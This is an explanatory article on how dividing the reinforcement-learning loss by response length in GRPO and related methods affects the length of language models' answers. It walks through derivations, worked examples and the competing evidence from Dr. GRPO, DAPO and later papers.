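# Dividing the loss by response length: how averaging rules shape answer length in reinforcement learning of language models

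## How a single reward becomes an update to every token

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. It is the main technique behind "reasoning" models, which write out pages of working before they answer. The score usually covers a whole answer, which consists of hundreds or thousands of word pieces called tokens, and the training code has to turn that one score into an adjustment for each token. It does this by adding up a quantity over the tokens and dividing the sum by the length of each answer, the number of tokens in the whole batch, or a constant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by each answer's own length makes wrong answers grow longer.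 Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the growth this explains.

### One token at a time

A language model takes a question $q$ and the text it has produced so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a preset length limit. The finished text is the response, $o$, and $|o|$ is its length in tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing the next action is called a policy. Here the policy is the model, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and each action is a token.

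The model ends an answer by producing an end token. It gives this token some probability at every position, and training can raise or lower that probability as it can for any other token. Apart from the length limit, no separate setting controls how long answers are.

A checker then scores the finished response. Liu and colleagues set the reward $R$ to 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 if it does not. For mathematics, Wolfe explains in the newsletter article *GRPO++*, the checker can match the model's final answer against a known one. For programming, it can run the code in a sandbox against test cases. The score does not depend on length, so a wrong answer of 200 tokens and one of 2,000 tokens both get 0.

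### From the reward to the tokens

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average reward over the responses the model might give. For one question that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o).$$

Changing the weights changes the probabilities and leaves the checker alone, so the gradient (the direction in weight space in which $J$ rises fastest) falls only on $\pi_\theta$. Nobody can sum over every possible response, but the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

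$$\nabla J = \sum_{o} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\, R(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big].$$

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm makes the product a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}).$$

So each sampled response contributes its reward times a sum of token gradients, $R(o)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$. Each term is the direction that makes one token more likely at its position. The same reward multiplies every term because the checker scores only the whole response, so in a correct response a pointless digression gets the same multiplier as the decisive step.

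The formal derivation does not divide by response length. Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the factor $1/|o|$ in many published formulas comes from common implementation practice.

### Why subtracting a baseline does no harm

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula above produces an update only from correct responses, because a reward of 0 makes the whole term zero. Training code therefore nearly always subtracts a baseline $b$, usually the average reward of comparable responses. The difference $A = R - b$ is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so wrong answers also produce an update.

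On average this changes nothing, provided $b$ does not depend on the response it is subtracted from:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\big] = b \sum_o \nabla \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so pushing all of them up equally has no net effect.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. Suppose a model has a single weight, the log-odds of giving the correct answer, and answers correctly a quarter of the time. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for a correct response and −0.25 for a wrong one. With a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, a correct response contributes 0.75 and a wrong one contributes nothing, so the average is 0.1875.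 With a baseline of 0.25, a correct response contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance drops from about 0.105 to about 0.047.

The baseline term also cancels only if every response has the same weight in the average. *TSBPO* (2026), a paper on training interactive agents, shows that the term does not necessarily cancel when the code divides each response's loss by its length.

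### GRPO

Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second neural network, about as large as the model in training, that learns to predict future reward. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

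$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. For example, if 16 of 64 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.7 for each correct response and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 64 fail, each reward equals the average, so the question yields no update.

Including a response's own reward in the group average only scales the advantage by a constant, although it appears to break the condition on $b$. Lambert shows that, before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times what it would be if the average covered only the other responses, or 63/64 for a group of 64. Dividing by the standard deviation is a more serious change because it gives some questions more influence than others. But it scales all responses to the same question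 equally, so it does not shift the balance between long and short ones.

The objective that GRPO maximises is, leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}, \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big).$$

The sums run over the responses in the group and over the tokens of each, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the response. The clipping stops a token from gaining further once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. On the first gradient step the two sets of weights are identical, every $\rho$ equals 1, and the gradient of each term is just $\hat{A}_i \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$,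 the same quantity as in the derivation above. The original DeepSeekMath run took a single step per batch of samples, so there the clipping never came into play. The factor $1/|o_i|$ did. (The same paper writes a $1/|o|$ into its statement of PPO as well.)

That run used about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. A trained reward model scored the responses. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO became widely known when DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1. Wolfe describes it as the method behind most open-source reasoning models, so many groups also adopted its divisor.

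### Three divisors

Write the loss of one token as $\ell_{i,t} = -A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$, with a minus sign because training code minimises. For a batch of $N$ responses, the three averaging rules are:

$$\text{Per-response mean:}\quad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

$$\text{Batch token mean:}\quad L = \frac{1}{\sum_{j}|o_j|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

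$$\text{Fixed divisor:}\quad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

The original GRPO uses the per-response mean. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that divides by a fixed constant $C$ instead and drops the standard deviation. They suggest setting $C$ to the token limit and note that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient.

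In this example, a batch contains two responses, one of 200 tokens and one of 2,000, and $C$ is 4,000. A token's weight is the number that multiplies its loss, and a response's weight is the sum of its tokens' weights.

| Rule | One token of the 200 | One token of the 2,000 | Whole 200-token response | Whole 2,000-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | 1/400 | 1/4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
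| Batch token mean | 1/2,200 | 1/2,200 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Fixed divisor (4,000) | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The per-response mean gives the two responses equal weight, so each token of the short one counts ten times as much as a token of the long one. Under the other two rules, all tokens count the same and the long response has ten times the weight. Lambert runs the same comparison in code on responses of 4 and 7 tokens. The token gradients are 0.25 and 0.14 under the per-response mean and equal under the other two rules.

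Within a single batch, the batch token mean and the fixed divisor differ only by a constant factor, which a change in learning rate would cancel, but that factor varies between batches. If the next batch holds two responses of 2,000 tokens each, the batch token mean weights each token by 1/4,000 instead of the earlier 1/2,200, while the fixed divisor still weights it by 1/8,000. Under the batch token mean, the size of a response's update therefore also depends on the lengths of the other responses in its batch.

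The balance between shorter and longer responses also depends on how the code splits the batch. When a batch does not fit in memory, the code often processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients, which Lambert warns can flip that balance. In the extreme case, where each piece holds one response and the code divides by the number of tokens in that piece, the batch token mean becomes the per-response mean.

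A response with ten times the weight moves the model less than ten times as far, because its token gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. When the responses come from the current model, each token's gradient averages to zero given the tokens before it (by the baseline argument applied to one token), so the size of the sum grows roughly with the square root of the length. If the tokens are otherwise alike, the summed gradient of the 2,000-token response is about 3.2 times as large as that of the 200-token one. After each sum is divided by its response's length, the longer response's gradient is about a third as large as the shorter one's.

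### What the papers call them

The names for these averaging rules are inconsistent. Lambert calls a PPO formula that divides by the response's own length the "per-token version", but a few pages later uses "per-token normalization" for dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes dividing by a response's length as putting responses on "a per-token scale", though it does this within a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) calls the per-response mean "sequence aggregation" and the batch token mean "token aggregation". *ARLArena* (2026), on training agents, calls the same two rules "seq-mean-token-mean" and "token-mean", and *Learning When to Think* (2026) shortens "seq-mean-token-mean" to "SMTM".

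Part of the trouble is that a rule's name can describe either what the code divides by or what ends up with equal weight. Dividing each response's loss by its own length produces an average per token and also gives every sequence equal weight, so the rule can reasonably be called "per-token" or "per-sequence". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, shows that the rules differ by a single line of code, which makes it easy to use one while describing another. From here on, *per-response mean*, *batch token mean* and *fixed divisor* refer to the three formulas above, whatever name a cited paper uses.

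### Reward and reinforcement

Reward is the number the checker returns for a finished response. Reinforcement is the change in a behaviour's probability that the training update then produces. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* focuses on reinforcement, describing reward by its mechanical effect of strengthening some computations inside a network. The averaging rule helps determine how much reinforcement a given reward produces. A 200-token and a 2,000-token wrong answer to the same question receive the same reward and the same advantage, but under the per-response mean each token of the shorter one gets ten times the downward push.

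## The case that dividing by length encourages long wrong answers

### Longer answers as a sign of reasoning

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, the model that set off the wave of interest in early 2025, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason, because the longer answers contained passages in which it checked its work, noticed a mistake and tried again. These passages became known as "Aha moments".

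Longer reasoning often does help, which made that interpretation attractive. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a newsletter review of that spring's papers, describes a Kimi k1.5 experiment in which a smaller model could match a larger one by writing longer chains of reasoning. The growth in length was also easy to reproduce. Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups saw it in models with one to seven billion parameters.

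In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, published on 7 February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 competition mathematics questions to base models that had undergone no reinforcement learning and searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". They found such phrases in every model family except Llama, so the self-checking was there before reinforcement learning began. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of these phrases occurred in wrong answers, so much of its self-checking did not help.

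In the same study, the team tracked answer length while training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. An answer that the checker could not parse earned 0, a properly formatted wrong answer 0.1, and a right one 1. Length dropped sharply until about step 88, then surged. The team thought the model first learned to finish within the token limit in the required format, which earned the easy 0.1 and removed many long failures, and then sought the full reward by making more attempts per answer. In a second run, on mathematics, length fell for about 1,700 gradient steps before rising, and the number of self-checking phrases did not track it. At this stage the team attributed the length curve entirely to how answers were rewarded, not to the averaging rule.

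### The argument from the divisor

Six weeks later, the group's account centred on the averaging rule. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues argued that the growth "may also be attributed" to a bias in the GRPO objective. They did not claim that the divisor explains all of the growth.

The argument is that averaging the loss over each response's tokens gives each token of a shorter answer a larger update. For right answers, the update raises probability, so training favours shorter ones. For wrong answers, it lowers probability, so longer ones lose less and training favours length.

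Interconnects compares two correct answers of 10 and 1,000 tokens, each finishing with an end token. When the loss is divided by length, the update raises the probability of that token a hundred times more strongly in the short answer. If both answers are wrong, the update instead lowers the probability of stopping after 10 tokens a hundred times more strongly than the probability of stopping after 1,000. A model that has become less likely to stop at token 10 keeps writing, even though the reward does not favor longer answers.

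*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (April 2025), by a second group, reports the same two effects. In its mathematical analysis of the PPO loss, wrong answers tend to make responses longer, while right answers encourage shorter ones. For GRPO, it finds that responses grow when the advantage is negative and stop growing or shrink when it is positive. It adds that GRPO has collapse modes, which make it poorly suited to enforcing concise answers.

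### Four answers

A small idealised model, which does not come from Liu and colleagues' paper, makes the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose a question has four possible answers, all equally likely at first: one right and one wrong answer of 200 tokens, and one right and one wrong answer of 2,000 tokens. Half the answers are right, so with rewards of 1 and 0 the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Each update divides each answer's advantage by its length, adds the result to that answer's log-probability, and then rescales the four probabilities so that they sum to 1. The advantages stay fixed for 400 updates.

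| Answer | Added per update | Added after 400 updates | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.0025 | +1 | 25% | 53% |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.1 | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.0025 | −1 | 25% | 7% |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.1 | 25% | 18% |

Training raises accuracy from 50% to 75%, but it also raises the long answer's share of wrong answers from 50% to 71%, and the average wrong answer grows from 1,100 tokens to about 1,480. Among right answers, the long one's share falls from 50% to 29%, and the average length falls to about 720 tokens. With a fixed divisor, whatever its value, both right answers would get the same addition and both wrong answers the same subtraction, so the long answer's share would stay at 50% among both right and wrong answers.

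The growth of wrong answers does not depend on the particular numbers. Give every wrong answer to the question the same advantage, $-a$, and let $L$ be the length of a wrong answer. For a small update, the change in the average length of the wrong answers is the covariance between an answer's length and the amount added to its log-probability:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}[L] \approx \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(L, -\frac{a}{L}\right) = a\left(\mathbb{E}[L]\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{L}\right] - 1\right) \ge 0.$$

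The inequality holds because the average of $1/L$ is always at least 1 divided by the average of $L$, and the two are equal only when all the lengths are the same. In the example, the average length is 1,100 and the average of $1/L$ is 0.00275, so their product is 3.025. The first update lengthens the average wrong answer by about one token. Large updates also shift probability towards longer wrong answers, because each update multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by $e^{-a/L}$, which is closer to 1 for longer answers. As long as wrong answers differ in length, their average length can only go up. For right answers the sign flips, so their average length can only go down.

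In the same model, the average length over all four answers falls from 1,100 tokens to about 910, because right answers become both more common and shorter. The first update leaves this average unchanged, since the extra length among failures exactly offsets the lost length among successes. The divisor would lengthen the average answer in this model only if right answers started out longer than wrong ones. So the argument predicts a widening length gap between failures and successes, but on its own it does not predict the rise in overall length that people saw in R1-Zero.

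Real networks differ from the example in two ways that could change this result. First, a network chooses tokens and cannot adjust the probability of each complete answer separately. When it chooses whether to stop, it may have little information about whether the answer so far is right. If it had none, the upward pushes on stopping from right answers and the downward pushes from wrong ones would cancel, and wrong answers would not diverge in length from right ones. Wrong answers lengthen separately only to the extent that the network can distinguish their text from that of right answers. Second, the example assumes that one unit of push per token changes a long answer's total probability no more than a short one's. A long answer has more tokens to push, and accounting for this would shift the point at which a rule is neutral between lengths. This is one reason why the batch token mean and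 the fixed divisor also have critics.

### Five codebases

GRPO could not fully explain the growth in answer length, because some of the groups that reproduced it had trained with PPO. The standard PPO objective sums over an answer's tokens without dividing by their number. Liu and colleagues therefore examined the PPO loss code in five open-source projects: the general-purpose training libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had set out to reproduce R1-Zero's results. All five divided each answer's loss by its length. According to Liu and colleagues, this mismatch between formula and code predated GRPO.

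Liu and colleagues speculate that the habit of dividing by length came from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining code packs documents end to end into blocks of a fixed size and usually takes the mean of the loss over each block. Every block has the same number of tokens, so the mean is the sum divided by a constant, which keeps the loss in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, each row of the batch holds one answer followed by padding, and the code takes the mean over the answer's tokens only. The operation looks the same in the code, but its divisor now varies from answer to answer. Liu and colleagues did not trace the history of any of the five codebases to check this explanation.

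Interconnects accepts the description of the code but objects to treating it as a mistake. Averaging within each response had long been standard practice in training on human preferences, where developers watched the reward and paid little attention to how length changed. One argument for it is that it limits the effect of a single very odd token on the rest of the batch. Many of those systems penalise the model for straying from its starting point, and such a token can make that penalty extremely large. The reviewer initially thought weighting by question made more sense than weighting by token, because the model has to learn different behaviour for different questions.

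The audit removes an objection, since a replication that used PPO could have had the same length bias as one that used GRPO. But the audit only examined the loss functions, so it does not show that the divisor caused responses to grow longer in those replications. Showing that would require running the same code with only the divisor changed.

### Training with and without the divisor

For their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. They used the prompt that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. During training they tracked reward and answer length, and they tested the model on five math benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

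Under both methods, answers lengthened as the reward rose, as had been seen in R1-Zero. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO model kept writing longer answers for little further gain, while the Dr. GRPO model's answers did not show the same runaway growth. On the test problems, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's. Liu and colleagues show these lengths only as curves, so the difference can't be stated much more precisely.

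The experiment fits the argument for wrong answers, but less clearly for right ones. The per-response mean should make right answers shorter, yet the paper's abstract describes GRPO as lengthening responses in general, "especially for incorrect outputs". Length also rose under Dr. GRPO, whose averaging rule does not favour long failures, so something other than the divisor lengthened answers in at least part of that run. The paper also compares R1-Zero with its base model and attributes the greater length of R1-Zero's wrong answers to harder questions.

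On accuracy, Liu and colleagues claim only that Dr. GRPO maintains reasoning performance while using fewer tokens. Interconnects calls the lack of improvement in final performance the downside of the result. Getting the same score from shorter answers is still useful, because every token takes computing time. But an unchanged score is weak evidence that the extra tokens were wasted unless the comparison is precise enough to rule out a small loss in accuracy, and comparisons of single training runs seldom are.

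The second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that is much weaker at mathematics. Under GRPO, its accuracy and answer length rose together, which could have been taken as a sign that long reasoning was emerging in Llama too. Dr. GRPO reduced the growth in length. The authors suggest that the increase "might be due to the optimization bias".

They also trained three versions of the Llama model with Dr. GRPO to see how much earlier training on mathematics matters. The plain version's average score on the five test sets rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version first trained on a large collection of mathematical web text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third, trained on that text and then on questions joined to their answers, rose from 0.14% to 20.7%. These results are informative about pretraining, but the paper's results table has no matching GRPO runs, so they don't measure the divisor's effect.

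The paper's best-known result has the same limitation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with Dr. GRPO on the harder MATH questions, solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The best of the similarly trained seven-billion-parameter models in the paper's comparison solved 8 (26.7%). This gap cannot be credited to the averaging rule, because the other models came from different teams that used different training questions and prompts. The paper shows that the choice of prompt alone can move Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average across the five test sets from near zero to 38%.

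### Two changes at once

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The March 2025 version of the paper has no run that changes only the length divisor, so its experiments cannot show how much of the effect comes from each change.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the relative weight of answers to the same question, but it can still affect length by changing how much each question influences training. Suppose the model gives 16 answers to each question. If 8 are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles every advantage. If only 1 is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about 4.1. The hard question therefore has about twice as much influence, relative to the half-solved one, under GRPO as under Dr. GRPO. Very easy questions get the same boost.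 Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias and regard its removal as an improvement. They also note that hard questions tend to get longer answers. Reducing the influence of hard questions could therefore alter the length curves even if the loss were still divided by length, though the direction is hard to guess.

It is also not obvious that the boost was harmful. Interconnects reports an objection from the researcher Costa Huang about a question that the model gets right once in ten attempts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that one success an advantage of 3, compared with 1 for a success on a question the model gets right half the time. Without the division, the advantages are 0.9 and 0.5, so the rare success counts less than twice as much. That success may be the answer the model most needs to learn from.

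The effect of removing the standard deviation seems to depend on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing only the standard deviation improved both quality and variety when a learned model gave continuous, noisy scores. It had little effect when the reward was sparse and free of noise, as with a checker that returns 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues' setting is close to this second case, which makes it more plausible that the length divisor caused most of the effect in their runs.

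*GDPO* (2026) shows that removing the standard deviation from GRPO can have a drastic effect in another setting. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. After ordinary GRPO training, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. Without the standard deviation, none did, although accuracy hardly changed (29.3%, against 30.2% with it). Liu and colleagues used only one reward, so this result does not apply directly to their work, but it is a reason not to treat the standard deviation as a minor detail.

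*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) later tested the two changes in turn, in 80-step runs on grade-school mathematics with a one-billion-parameter model. One variant replaced only the length divisor with a constant, and another also dropped the standard deviation. Only the second, which is Dr. GRPO, beat the standard run with both random seeds, with accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%. The margins are about as large as the difference between the seeds, and the comparison covers accuracy, so it doesn't show which change shortens wrong answers.

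### The same complaint from DAPO

Four days before Liu and colleagues' paper came out, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University made a similar criticism in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, allowing answers of up to 20,480 tokens. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. Their method, also called DAPO, is GRPO with several changes, one of which replaces the per-response mean with the batch token mean.

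Yu and colleagues give two reasons against dividing by length, both based on the small weight it gives each token in a long answer. When a long answer is good, the model learns less from its reasoning than it could. Excessively long answers are often bad, full of gibberish or repeated words, and the penalty on each token is too weak to stop the pattern. They report that this led to an "unhealthy increase in entropy and response length", where entropy measures how random the model's choice of tokens is. The batch token mean removes the difference in token weights, but only among answers to the same question, because the total in their formula covers the answers to one question.

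The second reason is the same as Liu and colleagues' point about wrong answers, but the first is a different concern. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop the model from wasting tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues also wanted it to learn more from long correct answers. Yu and colleagues saw growth in length as useful within limits because it gives the model more room to explore, and they reported that their model developed habits of checking and backtracking that were virtually absent early in training. They therefore kept much of the early interpretation of length growth while rejecting GRPO's averaging rule. Interconnects slightly prefers their remedy to Dr. GRPO's. It adds that GRPO runs in its own early research and at other laboratories had failed in this way, with answers growing repetitive until they hit the length limit and test scores dropping to zero.

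Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured the score on AIME 2024 after each, averaging over 32 passes through the problems.

| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 |
| + a looser upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual reward penalty on very long answers | 41 |
| + batch token mean | 42 |
| + skipping questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

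The averaging rule raised the score by one percentage point, or about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, the smallest gain of the five changes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but say the rule made training more stable and the growth in answer length healthier. They support the claim about length with a plot.

The result probably understates the rule's effect, because the team changed the rule after two other steps had already dealt with the longest answers. The first removed answers cut off at the limit from the loss. The second subtracted a penalty from the reward once an answer passed 16,384 tokens, and the penalty grew to a full point at the limit. Very long wrong answers then earned a lower reward than short ones, which breaks the four-answer example's assumption that all wrong answers have the same advantage. The single point measures what the batch token mean adds to a system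 that already discourages extreme length, not what the change would have done to plain GRPO.

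## The case that answers grow longer for other reasons

In Liu and colleagues' main experiment, answers still grew longer after they removed the length divisor, so the divisor cannot explain all of the growth. Measurements in their appendix suggest its share is even smaller, at least for R1-Zero itself.

### Harder questions get longer answers

The team gave the same 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. They sorted the answers into right, wrong and badly formatted, dropped those that hit the length limit, and averaged the text length in each group.

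| Kind of answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Badly formatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before reinforcement learning and 1.65 times as long after it. Both grew about eightfold. If the per-response mean had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than right ones.

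Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions need more reasoning and also produce most of the mistakes, so wrong answers come out longer on average. They did not test this, but the possibility makes averages over many questions hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time. On the easy question, its right answers are 600 tokens long and its wrong ones 500. On the hard question, they are 2,200 and 2,000. Right answers are longer on both questions, yet across equal numbers of attempts at each, the average right answer has 1,000 tokens and the average wrong one about 1,810, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question.

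Such averages can also rise when no answer gets longer. If training raises the model's accuracy to 100% on the easy question and 50% on the hard one, and the four lengths stay the same, right answers now average about 1,130 tokens and wrong ones 2,000. This effect can't produce eightfold growth in every category on the same 500 questions. But the gap within individual questions could have widened even though the ratio in DeepSeek's figures stayed steady. R1-Zero corrected most of the base model's mistakes, so its right answers cover harder questions than the base model's, which lengthens the average right answer.

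GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question. Its updates therefore depend on how length and correctness are related within each question, which the table does not show.

### Counting the push toward length

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how that within-question relationship affects length. Their paper is mainly about a new way of assigning credit to tokens, but in an appendix they analyse ordinary GRPO with the batch token mean, the averaging rule they use in practice.

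Their starting point is that an answer's length depends on how likely the end token is at each position. A finished answer of $|o_i|$ tokens has $|o_i| - 1$ ordinary tokens and one end token. Making an ordinary token more likely leaves less probability for stopping at that position, so each one counts as a push of $+A_i$ toward length, where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Making the end token more likely is a push of $-A_i$. One answer therefore contributes $A_i(|o_i| - 2)$, and a group of $G$ answers to the same question contributes

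$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i |o_i| - 2\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i |o_i|.$$

The second sum vanishes because GRPO subtracts the group average, which makes the advantages add up to zero.

Now let a share $\mu$ of the answers be right, with rewards of 1 and 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, each right answer has the advantage $(1-\mu)/\sigma$, and each wrong one has $-\mu/\sigma$. There are $G\mu$ right answers and $G(1-\mu)$ wrong ones, so

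$$\Phi = \frac{G\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\left(\bar L_{\text{right}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}\right) = G\,\sigma\left(\bar L_{\text{right}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average length. Take 16 answers, of which 4 are right and average 1,000 tokens, while the 12 wrong ones average 1,400. Then $\sigma$ is 0.433 and the net push is 16 × 0.433 × (−400), or about −2,770. Training on this group makes answers shorter. If the two averages were the other way round, training would make them longer by the same amount.

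Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO is a "faithful amplifier" of whatever link between length and correctness already exists in the model's own samples. Padding an answer gains nothing unless longer answers are right more often. In the two-question example, GRPO would lengthen answers to both questions, even though long answers look worse in the combined averages. This makes part of the early reading of R1-Zero plausible again, namely that answers may grow because longer attempts at a given question succeed more often.

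The count is crude in that it treats every ordinary token as a push against stopping, when in the middle of a sentence the end token has almost no probability to lose. The only positions that matter are those where the model might plausibly have stopped, and their number need not rise in proportion to length. The idealised model behind the four-answer example avoids this problem by working with whole answers, and it gives the same result. If each update adds an answer's advantage to its log-probability, the average length changes by the covariance between length and advantage, which is exactly $\Phi/G$.

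There is also some direct evidence from Han and colleagues, who trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on mathematics with plain GRPO. Its answers gradually grew longer, even though the setup never divided an answer's loss by its length.

### The same count with the divisor put back

Han and colleagues did not repeat the calculation for the per-response mean, but it takes only one more step. Each token of answer $i$ now has the weight $1/|o_i|$, so the answer contributes $A_i(1 - 2/|o_i|)$ and the group's total is

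$$-2\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|} = 2G\sigma\left(\overline{1/L}_{\text{wrong}} - \overline{1/L}_{\text{right}}\right).$$

Here $\overline{1/L}$ is the average of one divided by the length. The idealised model leads to the same condition. With advantages of $1-\mu$ and $-\mu$, as in the four-answer example, the first-order change in the overall average length is

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] \approx \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(L, \frac{A}{L}\right) = \mathbb{E}[L]\,\mu(1-\mu)\left(\overline{1/L}_{\text{wrong}} - \overline{1/L}_{\text{right}}\right).$$

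So dividing by length raises the overall average length only when the average of $1/L$ is smaller for right answers than for wrong ones. In the four-answer example the two averages are equal, so the overall average length did not change at the first update even though the wrong answers grew longer. Attributing a rising overall average to the divisor therefore requires showing that this condition held in the run.

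Liu and colleagues' argument can hold, and in some cases the two averaging rules push answer length in opposite directions. Suppose half the answers to a question are right and have 1,000 tokens each, while the wrong ones are evenly split between 200 and 2,200 tokens. Wrong answers average 1,200 tokens, so training with equal token weights shortens answers. But the average of $1/L$ is 0.0027 for the wrong answers and 0.001 for the right ones, so training with the per-response mean lengthens answers, by about half a token in the first update. This happens because dividing by length penalizes the tokens of the 200-token wrong answers most heavily. The argument is therefore strongest for a model that often fails by stopping too early.

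### Answers that hit the limit

Both calculations assume that every answer ends with an end token. An answer that reaches the token limit has none, and it nearly always gets a reward of 0 because it stops before stating a result. Han and colleagues note that this limits length, since GRPO then lowers the probability of a very long run of ordinary tokens, with no end token to offset the effect.

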